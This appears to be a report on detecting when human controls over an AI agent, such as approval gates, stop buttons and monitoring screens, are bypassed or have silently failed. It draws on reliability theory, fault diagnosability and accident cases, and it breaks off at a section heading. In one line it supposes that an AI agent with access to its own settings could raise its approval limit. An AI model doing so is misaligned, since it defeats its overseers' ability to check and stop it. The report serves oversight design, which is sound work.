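# Making it visible when human control of an AI system is switched off

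## What it means for a human control to be engaged, disengaged or failed

A human control is a mechanism through which a person approves, stops, overrides or watches what an AI system does. Companies and public bodies use such controls to limit the damage when an AI system goes wrong, and some laws require them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of the systems the Act classes as high-risk. But someone may switch a control off for a good reason and forget to switch it back on, or the software behind it may crash, and the AI system may carry on as before. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. Even a well-designed control puts people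 in that position if it stops working without any sign.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. This agent reads each invoice, checks it against the order and sends a payment instruction to the bank. It must get the finance manager's approval before paying any invoice above €5,000.

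That requirement is an approval gate, a control that holds an action until a person allows it. The company also has a stop button, which halts the agent at any moment, and an override, which lets a person cancel a single payment before the bank sends the money. For live monitoring, a clerk watches a screen that lists payments as they go out. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring and intervention as the two basic processes of oversight. Each is of little use alone, because the clerk needs the stop button to act on what she sees and the screen to know when to press it. If the screen freezes on yesterday's payments, the stop button still works, but the company has in practice lost that control too.

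### Holding a control and having one that works

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines engagement and disengagement in terms of control points. A control point is a part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control, and it can be a physical switch or a software function. Engagement is the process in which a controller takes over a set of control points, and disengagement is the process of releasing them. A transfer of control consists of one party disengaging and another engaging.

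In this vocabulary, engagement describes a particular control point, not the AI system as a whole. The finance manager may hold the gate on bank transfers while nobody holds one on card payments, so the question "Is the human control on?" may have no single answer.

The definitions fall short for this report in two ways, though. First, ISO/IEC defines a controller as an authorized human "or another external agent". If the company replaced the finance manager with a checking program, the program would take over the control point and control would count as engaged, though no person would be approving anything. Second, taking over a control point doesn't guarantee that it works. The gate may be assigned to the finance manager alone on a day when the approval software has crashed.

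A stricter usage avoids both problems. A human control is engaged when it is connected, working and able to affect what the AI system does. It is disengaged when it has no effect on the system, whether by choice or by fault. ISO/IEC covers the second case with separate terms: a failure is a loss of the ability to perform as required, and an "out of control state" is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for instance because communication has broken down. A note in the specification adds that uncertain states are a subset of unsafe ones. Read plainly, that is a demanding position, since a company that couldn't tell whether its stop button worked would have to treat the agent as unsafe until it found out. (The specification also recommends that qualified people be able to observe each state.)

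### Four conditions

"Disengaged" still lumps together cases that call for different repairs, and it leaves out a case in which the mechanism works and the person doesn't. The conditions worth separating look like this in the invoice example:

| Condition | A €12,000 invoice reaches the gate | Someone needs the stop button |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | The payment waits until the finance manager decides | Pressing it halts the agent |
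| Bypassed | The agent pays without sending a request | Pressing it does nothing |
| Failed | The payment waits indefinitely or goes out unapproved, depending on the design | Pressing it does nothing |
| Working, but the person is absent or not looking | The payment waits in a queue, or goes out after a careless click | Pressing it would halt the agent, but nobody presses it |

A bypass is a deliberate disengagement, but it need not involve bad intent. Suppose the finance manager goes on leave at the end of the quarter, and a colleague raises the approval limit from €5,000 to €1 million so that suppliers are paid on time. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004), a standard vocabulary for computer failures, describes this kind of fault as deliberate but non-malicious. An operator introduces it to cope with an unforeseen situation, or by breaking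 a procedure without realizing the possible consequences. The paper adds that people often recognize such faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

A company whose gate has been bypassed is in a different position from one that never had a gate. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws this distinction with the example of a user who retrains a language model to remove its safety behaviour, which it classes as the failure or circumvention of a control, distinct from never having had one. The distinction matters for visibility because a bypassed gate is still in the procedures manual, and people keep relying on it. A company that never built a gate knows that it has none and may check its large payments some other way.

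When someone bypasses a control, at least that person knows, so the company can require them to record it or can make the software show the changed limit. When the approval software fails by itself, perhaps nobody knows, and a mechanism or test has to detect the fault before anyone can display it. A case can also be part bypass and part fault. If the colleague meant to type 50,000 but typed 500,000, they bypassed the control on purpose, but by more than they intended.

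The last row of the table is a different sort of problem. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has:

- causal power over the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation and of what to do about it;
- self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention;
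- intentions that fit the role.

Sterz and colleagues give a malfunctioning stop button as an example of a "pseudo-option", something that only seems to give a person influence. In their terms, bypasses and faults take away causal power. An absent or inattentive finance manager still has a working gate, but she lacks one of the other three conditions. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, which they count as a loss of self-control. With AI agents, a more likely cause of inattention is the number of requests, which leads to what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls "approval fatigue".

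A status display can report the condition of a control mechanism, but showing that someone is exercising judgment requires separate evidence. A lamp that accurately reports the condition of the gate will show "engaged" even while the finance manager clicks through forty requests without reading them.

### Losing a gate and losing a stop button

Approval gates and stop buttons behave very differently when they fail because the person plays a different part in causing the output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two roles. A person's role is constitutive if no run of the process can effectively produce an output without their contribution. It is corrective if the process produces outputs by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux call the constitutive person a gate and the corrective one a switch.

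An approval requirement and a time-limited veto can look almost identical on a screen. Suppose the finance manager sees a list of pending payments with a button beside each. In one version, a payment goes out only after she presses "approve". In the other, it goes out after thirty minutes unless she presses "object". Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role differs in kind between the two, although older scales of automation place them on neighbouring steps, as if the veto merely gave the machine a little more authority. If she takes a week's holiday, the payments wait for her return in the first version but go out without her review in the second.

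The same agent can be subject to both kinds of control, depending on the decision. For payments above €5,000, the company's control is constitutive. Below that sum, the agent pays by default and the clerk can only step in, so the control is corrective.

Losing a constitutive control can therefore stop the process. If the payment software releases money only after receiving an approval, a crash of the approval software holds up every large invoice, and the failure comes to light when a supplier complains. But this depends on how the engineers built the gate. A programmer worried about delays might have let payments go through whenever the approval software fails to answer within ten seconds. A crash would then remove the gate, and payments would continue without approval. On a strict reading of Baum and Laux's definition, this gate was never constitutive, because payments could always be made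 without the finance manager. It only seemed constitutive while the approval software was working. A bypass has a similar effect, since raising the limit to €1 million means that nearly every invoice is paid without her approval. She may notice that she receives fewer requests, or she may assume it is a quiet month.

Losing a corrective control causes no visible change. If the connection behind the stop button breaks, the agent still pays the same invoices in the same order. Baum and Laux make the underlying point about a person who watches and deliberately doesn't intervene. Her watching has no causal effect on that particular output, but it means that she would have prevented a defective one. A list of completed payments doesn't show whether a faulty payment would have been stopped. The broken button is therefore a hidden failure, meaning one that gives no sign until somebody needs the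 control or tests it.

Baum and Laux hold that oversight proper is a corrective role, and that an attentive person with a working switch may protect people better than someone who must approve everything and does so by rote. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) put it more bluntly in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, arguing that a gate people pass routinely supplies no oversight at all. If so, the better form of oversight is also the one whose loss is harder to notice. The blunt version seems to undervalue gates a little, because even when approval is thoughtless, a strict gate halts payments if the person disappears, which helps anyone trying to find out whether the control is still there.

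### Failing safe and failing visibly

When a control fails, a designer wants the failure to do little harm and somebody to notice it. Avižienis and colleagues treat these as separate properties, though engineers sometimes speak as if the first included the second. They call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit that correct service would have brought. Stopping is a common way to achieve this, and it suits the invoice agent, since a late payment usually costs less than a fraudulent one. They classify visibility under detectability. A failure is signaled if a mechanism detects it and gives a warning, and unsignaled otherwise.

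The strict approval gate can fail safe without failing visibly. If its software crashes, large payments stop, but the finance manager sees an empty queue, just as she does when no large invoices have come in. A gate can also fail visibly without failing safe, as when a red banner shows that it is down while the agent keeps making payments.

Each property covers a weakness in the other. A warning takes time to reach a person, who then needs time to act on it, and an agent can make many payments in the meantime, so a visible failure may still be expensive. A safe stop does more harm the longer it goes unexplained, and if suppliers are angry and nobody knows why payments have stopped, someone at the company will soon raise the approval limit. Stopping is itself dangerous for some systems, such as an autonomous vehicle in the fast lane, and these have to rely more on visibility.

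Two other cases strengthen the argument for visibility. A broken stop button doesn't by itself cause a safe stop, because the agent never depended on the button to keep running. For the agent to halt when the button breaks, something must detect the fault, and whatever detects it could also alert a person. A bypass doesn't trigger a safe stop either, because its purpose is to keep the system running. Fail-safe design therefore doesn't protect against the colleague who raised the limit, so someone has to be able to see that the limit has changed.

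Avižienis and colleagues list two ways any detecting mechanism, such as a warning, can fail. It can signal a loss that hasn't happened, which is a false alarm, or fail to signal one that has. The absence of warnings is therefore weak evidence that a control works, unless there is reason to think the warning mechanism works too.

### Who needs to see the state

"Somebody finds out" doesn't specify who. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers: a real-time layer, where people correct or halt single outputs; a systemic layer, where people look for patterns over many outputs and change the system; and a compliance layer, where people enforce rules and contracts. In the invoice company these correspond roughly to an operator, a supervisor and an auditor. The clerk and the finance manager are operators, and they need to know now whether the stop button and the gate work.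 The head of finance, as supervisor, needs to know how often and for how long people bypass the gate. An auditor arriving in March may need to establish whether the gate was engaged on a particular afternoon in November, which requires a record because a lamp can't show it.

Gaube and colleagues stress that one person can hold more than one of these roles. Mitchell and colleagues observe that users of AI agents often do, pursuing their own task while approving the agent's steps. If the person delayed by the gate can also switch it off, nobody else will know about the bypass unless they can see the gate's state. Baum and Laux suggest placing an independent overseer at a higher layer when the operator has two roles, but that overseer can only help if they can see the control's state from there.

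People outside the organisation may also want to know whether a human control is working. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, since published as IEEE 7001-2021. The draft sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, because a person who uses a robot and an engineer who repairs it need different information in different forms. In the paper's description, the levels for bystanders first require an autonomous system to identify itself as one, then add warnings about the data it collects. A pedestrian beside a delivery robot might also like to know whether anyone can stop it, and a supplier whose bank details a fraudster has altered might like to know whether a person looked at the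 payment.

These audiences can receive conflicting reports. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure inconsistent when users perceive it differently, and some may perceive correct service. For example, the finance manager's settings page may show the gate as on, while the bank's log shows a €40,000 transfer that nobody approved.

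## Theory: when two states can be told apart, and what a hidden failure costs

Reliability engineers use average unavailability as a standard measure for equipment that sits idle most of the time, like the invoice company's stop button. It is the long-run fraction of time in which the equipment wouldn't work if somebody needed it. It depends on how often the equipment fails and how long each failure lasts, and a hidden failure lasts at least until somebody finds it.

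### How long a dead button stays dead

Suppose the button fails at a constant rate, λ, of 0.1 failures a year, or once in ten years on average. When it fails, nobody's screen shows it. The company relies on a proof test, which is a deliberate trial of a control to find hidden failures. An engineer presses the button once a year and checks that the agent halts, so the test interval, T, is one year.

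Right after a successful test the button works. The chance that it has failed by some later time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. So the chance climbs in nearly a straight line, from zero after one test to λT just before the next, and its average over the interval is half the final value:

average unavailability ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

With these numbers that is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.05. (The exact exponential gives 0.048.) On average the company goes without a working stop button for 18 days a year. In about nine years out of ten the button works all year, and in the tenth it is dead for roughly six months while the clerk believes it works.

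Now suppose the clerk sees at once when the button fails, and the repair time, R, is four hours. The unavailability is then λR. Four hours is 4/8,760 of a year, so this comes to about 0.00005, or 24 minutes a year. Lundteigen and Rausand draw the same contrast in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* for safety-instrumented systems, which automatically shut down an industrial process when it becomes dangerous. A detected failure leaves such a system out of action for perhaps a few hours while it is restored, but an undetected one can last until the next test or the next demand, which is when the system is next needed.

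The button is the same in both cases, so λ cancels out of the ratio between the two formulas, leaving T/2R, here about 1,100. To get the same improvement with yearly tests and no warning, the company would have to buy a button that fails once in eleven thousand years.

The formulas look alike and are easy to confuse. PTC's *Lambda-Tau Calculations*, a help page for reliability software, uses τ for an inspection interval, a repair time or a mission time, depending on the model. Entering four hours where the year belongs makes a system look much more reliable than it is.

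### When nine failures in ten show

Few monitors catch everything. The company's software might check the connection between the button and the agent every minute, but not whether the agent would obey the signal if it came. Let c be the share of failures that show at once. The rest wait for the yearly test:

average unavailability ≈ cλR + (1 − c)λT/2

If c is 0.9, the visible failures contribute about 0.00004 and the hidden ones 0.005. The total is about 0.005, a hundred times what it would be if every failure were visible.

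| How failures of the button come to light | Average unavailability | Time without a button, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly test only | 0.05 | 18 days |
| Monthly test only | 0.004 | 1.5 days |
| 90% show at once, yearly test for the rest | 0.005 | 1.8 days |
| 99% show at once, yearly test for the rest | 0.0005 | 5 hours |
| All show at once | 0.00005 | 24 minutes |

The hidden tenth of failures accounts for roughly 99% of the time without a working button, because each hidden failure lasts about 1,100 times as long as a visible one. The two groups would contribute equally only if 99.9% of failures were visible. Faster repairs would therefore barely reduce the time without a button. The company would do better to find out what the hidden failures are, or to test more often.

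More testing has limits too. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on reliability give a fuller formula, which adds up the downtime over one cycle of standby, testing and repair and divides it by the length of the cycle:

Q = [Q₀tₛ + (1 − Q₀)λtₛ²/2 + tₜ + f_R t_R] / t_c

Here tₛ, tₜ and t_R are the times for standby, testing and repair, t_c is the whole cycle, and f_R is the share of cycles that need a repair. The λtₛ²/2 in the middle is the same triangle as before. Q₀ covers defects the test doesn't examine. If the engineer always tries the button on a copy of the agent, a fault in the live agent's connection belongs to Q₀, and testing the copy won't reduce it.

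The testing time matters if the button is out of service during the test, for example because the engineer has to disconnect it for an hour. More frequent tests find failures sooner but keep the button disconnected for more of the time. Leaving Q₀ and repairs aside, the unavailability is λT/2 + tₜ/T, which is smallest when T = √(2tₜ/λ). That gives a test every 17 days and an unavailability of about 0.005. On these assumptions, even the best testing schedule leaves the button unavailable more than a hundred times as much as a button whose failures show immediately.

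### Bypasses that nobody ends

A test can also cause the control to fail. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), a manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a computer program called FRANTIC whose model of periodic testing includes failures that the tests cause. For example, an engineer who disconnects the button for a test may forget to reconnect it.

The arithmetic for forgotten bypasses is the same, with the rate of forgetting in place of λ. Suppose the invoice company's staff raise the approval limit four times a year, for two days each time, and forget to lower it again once in every forty times. The planned bypasses disengage the gate for eight days a year, an unavailability of 0.022. Forty bypasses take ten years, so the rate of forgetting is 0.1 a year. If only the yearly audit checks the setting, forgetting adds another 0.05, and one forgotten bypass disengages the gate,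 on average, for more than twice as many days as the other thirty-nine combined. A banner that prompted the finance manager to restore the limit within a day would cut the 0.05 to about 0.0003.

The average unavailability for planned bypasses probably understates the problem, because it counts the hours the gate is disengaged rather than the invoices that go through unchecked. People bypass the gate when it gets in their way, which happens most when many large invoices come in. If a third of the year's large invoices arrive during those eight days, the gate misses a third of the payments it is meant to check, even though it is disengaged only 2% of the time.

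### Would anyone notice in normal work?

All of this depends on separating failures people would notice from those they wouldn't. Airlines had to do this for thousands of aircraft parts, and Nowlan and Heap (1978) set out a method for it in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*. They call a function evident if the operating crew would notice its loss during their normal duties, and hidden otherwise.

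Some hidden functions are active all the time but give no sign when they stop. When an aircraft's fire detector is quiet, for example, there may be no fire or the detector may be broken. Other hidden functions, like the fire extinguisher, are inactive until needed, and the crew learn whether the extinguisher works when they try to use it. The stop button is like the extinguisher. If the company also had software that flagged suspicious payments on the clerk's screen, that software would be like the detector.

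The approval gate is harder to classify. It compares every invoice with the limit, so in a sense it is always active, but its effect is visible only when a large invoice comes in. If the gate were switched off in a firm that pays ten large invoices a day, the finance manager would probably notice by the afternoon that she had received no approval requests. In a firm that pays two a year, the same gate has a hidden function. The classification depends on the control's job and who observes it, so a change in the business can alter it even if the software stays the same.

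A hidden failure does no direct harm, or it wouldn't be hidden, but it makes harm more likely because a second failure no longer has to coincide with the first. Nowlan and Heap illustrate this with two parts that each have a 1% chance of failing on a flight. If both work at take-off, they will both fail on the same flight once in 10,000 flights. If one is already dead at take-off, the chance of losing both rises to one in 100. If the invoice company's clerk needs the stop button once every five years, an unavailability of 0.05 means she will press a dead button about once a century. With an unavailability of 0.00005, it is about once in a hundred thousand years, though nobody should take that figure literally, for reasons given below.

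A backup can hide the failure of the part it backs up. Nowlan and Heap mention aircraft elevator controls with an inner and an outer shaft, which let the aircraft fly normally after one shaft has broken. If the company's bank also telephoned to confirm large transfers, it might stop a fraudulent invoice that a broken approval gate had let through, and the broken gate could go unnoticed.

On a fleet of Boeing 747s in the first ten months of 1975, crews originated 66.1% of the failure reports made away from the maintenance base. The rest included faults that mechanics caught before they became failures, and failures the crew couldn't normally see. Because these are counts of reports, they leave out any failure that nobody had yet found.

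Nowlan and Heap list only four kinds of scheduled maintenance task: inspecting a part for signs of a coming failure, reworking it before a set age, discarding it before a set age, and inspecting it for failures that the crew hasn't noticed. Rework and discard make little sense for software, which doesn't wear out, and a program seldom shows signs that it is about to crash. So a company that controls an AI agent through software depends heavily on checking for failures that have already happened unnoticed.

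### The same payments from two different gates

Nowlan and Heap's method relies on judgment to decide whether the crew would notice a failure. Control theorists have put a related question in a form that a computer can check. They model a machine as a discrete-event system, which jumps between a limited number of states as events occur. An observer sees only some of these events, and the fault is one the observer doesn't see.

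In *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995), Meera Sampath and four colleagues define when such an observer can detect the fault. P(w) denotes what the observer sees of a sequence of events w. A fault f is diagnosable if there is some number n such that, for every sequence s ending in f and every continuation t of at least n events, every possible sequence w with P(w) = P(st) also contains f. The observer can therefore rule out every fault-free explanation of the observations at most n events after the fault.

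The invoice agent needs only four states:

```
   s (repeats)                    s (repeats)
   ENGAGED ----- f (unseen) ----> DISENGAGED
    |   ^                          |   ^
    q   a                          q   u
    v   |                          v   |
   WAITING                        NOT HELD
```

In the diagram, s is a small payment, q is a request for a large one, and a is the finance manager's decision. The letter u marks a large payment that leaves without a decision, and f is the moment the gate fails or somebody bypasses it. For simplicity, the agent handles one invoice at a time, the gate disengages only between invoices, and nobody repairs it. The observer reads a log of every event except f.

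If the agent makes four small payments, the log is s, s, s, s whether the gate is engaged or had disengaged before the first one. The fault isn't diagnosable, because the agent can make any number n of small payments after the gate disengages and the log will still match that of an engaged gate.

A standard algorithm gives the same result. It builds a diagnoser, an automaton that lists every state the system could be in, given the log so far. After one small payment the list is "engaged or disengaged", and further small payments don't change it. According to Klaus Schmidt's lecture notes from Çankaya University, a fault is diagnosable if and only if the diagnoser has no indeterminate cycle, which is a loop that can go on forever while the log fits both a faulty and a fault-free explanation. The four-state agent's diagnoser has such a cycle, so the fault isn't diagnosable. The diagnoser can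 grow exponentially with the size of the system, but Schmidt cites faster methods from 2001 and 2002 that don't need one.

The design still fails if we relax the definition to assume that a large invoice eventually arrives, as it would at any real company. When it arrives, q appears in the log whether or not the gate is engaged. Only u, the unapproved payment, distinguishes the two cases, so the observer can't tell that the gate was off until the €40,000 has been paid.

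The finance manager may be worse placed than the observer, because her queue is as empty after several large invoices have gone out unapproved as it is in a quiet month. Someone who compares the bank's log with the record of approvals could tell the two cases apart, so diagnosability always depends on what a particular person can see.

### Asking the gate a question, or making it report

One fix is to force the revealing event to happen when it can't cause harm. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, point out that engineers often design a system's controller and its fault diagnosis separately, although the controller's design can affect whether faults can be diagnosed. They propose designing the two together.

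For the invoice company, this could mean a rule that after at most fifty small payments the agent must submit a test invoice, payable to another of the company's own accounts so that the company keeps the money. The rule prevents an endless run of small payments. If the gate disengages, the log will show it within 52 events: fifty small payments, the test request, and the test payment going out without a decision.

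A test invoice for €5,001 will expose a limit that somebody has raised to €6,000 or to €1 million, but one for €20,000 would miss the smaller change. The test invoice must take the same path as a real one. If a programmer gives test invoices a separate branch in the code, the log will only show that this branch works, even if the control is off for real invoices.

Alternatively, the company could have the gate send a separate signal, called a heartbeat, every minute while it is engaged. Heartbeats are sent at fixed intervals, so a missing one means that the sender or the link has failed.

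A heartbeat doesn't help in the model as it stands, because the diagnoser uses only the order of events, and a log with no heartbeat is consistent with a gate that is about to send one. A missing heartbeat is evidence only if the observer has a clock. *Detectability and Diagnosability of Discrete Event Systems* (2005) describes an extension, due to Stavros Tripakis, that lets a diagnoser also use the delays between events. Two minutes of silence from a gate that should report every minute then indicates a failure as clearly as an alarm would.

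A heartbeat also reveals only the failures that its source checks for. If it comes from a small program that checks whether the gate's software is running, it will stop when the software crashes but continue when a colleague raises the limit to €1 million. The model above groups crash and bypass together as f, but a designer should separate them, because a signal may make one diagnosable and not the other. To cover the bypass as well, the heartbeat could include the limit currently in force.

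### What a display has to keep apart

A diagnoser has a perfect memory of the log, but a person who glances at a screen during other work may not know what happened ten minutes ago. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, analyse a case in which this nearly caused a crash.

Degani was driving on a highway in slow traffic on a rainy night, and set the cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. At his exit he took his foot off the pedal, expecting the car to slow down. When its speed fell to just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

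This is mode confusion, an operator's mistaken belief about which mode an automated system is in. Andre and Degani show that the car's switches were in the same position whether the cruise control was merely on, with no speed set, or engaged and temporarily overridden by the pedal. In the first mode the car keeps slowing down, and in the second it stops slowing at 40. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly couldn't have predicted which would happen from the controls alone. He would have had to remember pressing a button ten miles earlier, and Andre and Degani hold that a display shouldn't require that. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens, but an engineer could have found the ambiguity on a drawing of the dashboard.

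Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann turned this kind of analysis into a formal check in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). The check goes through every combination of actual and displayed machine state that can occur. The interface fails if the same display can appear in two modes that require the user to act differently or expect something different.

An interface can meet the criterion without showing everything. The finance manager needs to know whether the approval gate will hold the next large invoice, but not which of two servers runs the gate, so one display can stand for both servers. A settings page that shows "Approval limit: €5,000" both when the gate works and when its software has crashed fails the criterion, however clearly it presents the number.

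Diagnosability is less strict than Degani and Heymann's check because it allows a delay of n events and lets the observer reason from the whole history. A diagnosable system can therefore have a display that fails the check. For example, an analyst with the full log could work out that the gate is down, but the manager at her desk could not.

### Three ways to wire a lamp

The display itself can fail. The simplest display is a lamp on the finance manager's desk, wired to the approval gate.

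| Design | Engaged, bulb working | Disengaged, bulb working | Engaged, bulb dead | Disengaged, bulb dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lamp, lit when engaged | Lit | Dark | Dark | Dark |
| One lamp, lit when disengaged | Dark | Lit | Dark | Dark |
| Green lamp for engaged, red lamp for disengaged | Green | Red | Both dark | Both dark |

The row for the pair covers the case where the bulb that should be lit is dead. If the other bulb is dead, the pair looks normal until the gate changes state.

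All three designs pass when their bulbs work. If the bulbs are dead, all three fail a strict reading of the criterion, as any lamp would, because they stay dark whether or not the gate is engaged. With a lamp that lights when the gate is disengaged, darkness is the normal display, so a dead bulb hides a disengaged gate. If the lamp instead lights when the gate is engaged, darkness is already a reason to check. A dead bulb then causes a false alarm, which is a nuisance, but a lit lamp still means the gate is engaged.

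The lamp that lights when the gate is disengaged can also fail unnoticed, because it is dark almost all the time. Suppose the bulb and the gate fail independently, each at a rate of λ = 0.1 times a year, and an engineer tests both once a year (T = 1). A gate failure stays hidden only if the bulb has died earlier in the same year. Averaged over the year, the chance that the gate is disengaged without anyone knowing is λ²T²/6, or about 0.0017, more than thirty times the 0.00005 it would be if the bulb never died. If the lamp were instead lit while the gate was engaged, it would go dark as soon as its bulb died, and somebody could replace the bulb the same day.

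The pair of lamps needs an extra bulb, but it distinguishes a known loss of control from a failure of the display. Red means that the gate is disengaged, and two dark lamps mean that nobody knows whether it is. This helps whoever has to decide whether to call an engineer for the gate or replace a bulb, as long as they treat two dark lamps as a disengaged gate until they find out.

The reasoning above applies to bulbs, which go dark when they fail. A software display often freezes instead, so a green icon can stay green after the display has failed. A screen therefore needs a way to show whether it is up to date, such as a timer that turns the icon grey when heartbeat signals stop arriving.

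### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The small numbers above come from multiplying probabilities together, which is valid only if the failures are independent. The *Fault Tree Handbook* warns that common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several parts, can often dominate random hardware failures. If the approval gate and its warning lamp run on the same server, one crash disables both. If that happens in one gate failure in twenty, it adds 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, for the lamp that lights when the gate is disengaged, which is more than all the independent bulb failures contributed. The lamp that lights when the gate is engaged is much less affected, because the crash that disables the gate also turns the lamp off.

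Demands may not be independent of failures. A fraudster who can change a supplier's bank details may also be able to change the approval limit, and so might an AI agent with access to its own settings. The gate would then be disengaged exactly when the company needs it, and an average over the year would be irrelevant.

The constant failure rate is a simplifying assumption borrowed from hardware. An approval gate may run for three years without trouble and then break when someone installs an update, so "0.1 failures a year" describes it poorly. The ratio between hidden and visible failures is more reliable than the absolute numbers because it depends mostly on how long each kind lasts. It would make sense to test a software gate after every update as well as on fixed dates.

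Every model here also assumes that the lamp shows the gate's actual state, not just the command sent to the gate, and that no person or program has forged the heartbeat. The formulas assume that somebody is watching the lamp. The four-hour repair starts when somebody sees that the lamp is dark, so if it goes dark on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, the gate is out for about 64 hours and the unavailability rises from 0.00005 to 0.0007. Only experiments can show whether people notice that a lamp has gone out, even when they are sitting in front of it.

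## Accident reports: displays that hid a disengaged or failed control

An engineer can find an ambiguous lamp on a drawing, but accident investigations show, sometimes to the minute, what people in front of such a lamp do while something goes wrong. The cases here come from nuclear plants, an electricity grid, an airliner and missile batteries, and none involves a modern AI system. In some, the failed equipment was a valve or an alarm, not a human control as such. They are relevant because the people involved had the means to step in, but for a while their displays gave them no reason to.

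| Event | What the operators had in front of them | True state | How long the gap lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979, relief valve | A light showing the signal to close | Valve open | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979, emergency feedwater | Two correct lights, one under a tag | Valves closed on both lines | About 8 minutes |
| Davis-Besse, 1977, relief valve | No direct indication | Valve open | About 21 minutes |
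| FirstEnergy, 2003, grid alarms | No new alarms | Alarm software stopped | About 90 minutes |
| Salem 2, 1992, warning windows | Windows frozen in their last state | No window updating | About 90 minutes |
| Callaway, 1992, warning windows | About half the windows lit, the rest dark | No window working | 56 minutes, recognised two days later |
| Eastern 401, 1972, altitude hold | Possibly a light showing it as on | Altitude hold off, aircraft descending | About 4 minutes |

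### A command shown as a fact

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost the feedwater that its steam generators needed to carry off heat. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. As designed, a relief valve opened to release the pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, once the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The core overheated and partly melted.

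The control panel had a light for this valve, but it was connected to the electrical signal that operated the valve, not to the valve itself. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the operators relied on the light, believed the valve had closed, and didn't heed other indications. BTW Media, a news site, lists some of these: a drain pipe hotter than normal, rising radiation in the reactor building, a sump filling with water, and falling pressure in the cooling system.

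Engineers distinguish a device's actual state from its commanded state, the state a person or program told it to take. A display driven by a measurement of the actual state gives positive indication. The light at Three Mile Island showed only the commanded state, so it looked the same whether the valve had closed or jammed open. It would have failed Degani and Heymann's check for ambiguous displays. The bulb and wiring worked, so testing them would have found nothing wrong. The invoice company's settings page has the same defect if it shows the limit somebody saved instead of the one the gate applies.

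The plant had added the light because the valve had stuck open at the same reactor a year earlier. So people already knew that this failure was hidden, but the light they added showed only the command sent to the valve. Presumably it was easier to wire the light to the signal than to put a sensor on the valve.

Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that pressure in the cooling system fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. A later NRC catalogue of events that could have led to core damage lists a missing relay in the valve's control circuit as the cause. According to Devanney's blog post *A Little Background*, the operators had no direct indication that the valve was open and assumed it had closed. After about 20 minutes,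 they worked out what was happening and stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve on the same line.

The operators at both plants therefore started with the same false belief. At Davis-Besse nothing on the panel confirmed it, which may be why they gave it up sooner. At Beznau, a Swiss plant whose control room had a mechanical indicator of the valve's position, operators reportedly recognised a stuck-open valve in about three minutes, compared with 21 minutes at Davis-Besse, which had no indication, and 142 at the other plant, which had a misleading one.

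The order fits the theory, but the evidence is three events at plants that differed in other ways. Davis-Besse was running at low power, so its operators had more time before the core was in danger. The instructions mattered too. The President's Commission found that Three Mile Island's emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve didn't state that the plant would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

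News of the earlier event at Davis-Besse might have helped at Three Mile Island as much as a better light. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* is a first-person account by someone who knew about that event and recognised the stuck valve from a television report that weekend. He couldn't believe that the people at Three Mile Island hadn't known what happened at Davis-Besse.

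Three Mile Island also had a display that was correct but didn't help. The emergency pumps started as they should to replace the lost feedwater, but a valve was closed on each of the two lines, so no water could reach the steam generators. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The operators took about eight minutes to find the closed valves and open them.

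The operators already had positive indication, so adding it would not have solved the problem. A tag, itself a notice about the state of some equipment, had covered the indicator. On a computer screen, a pop-up window or a long list of messages can hide a status indicator in the same way. After the accident, the NRC wrote new rules on what control rooms must show, including the actual position of relief valves.

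### Silence read as good news

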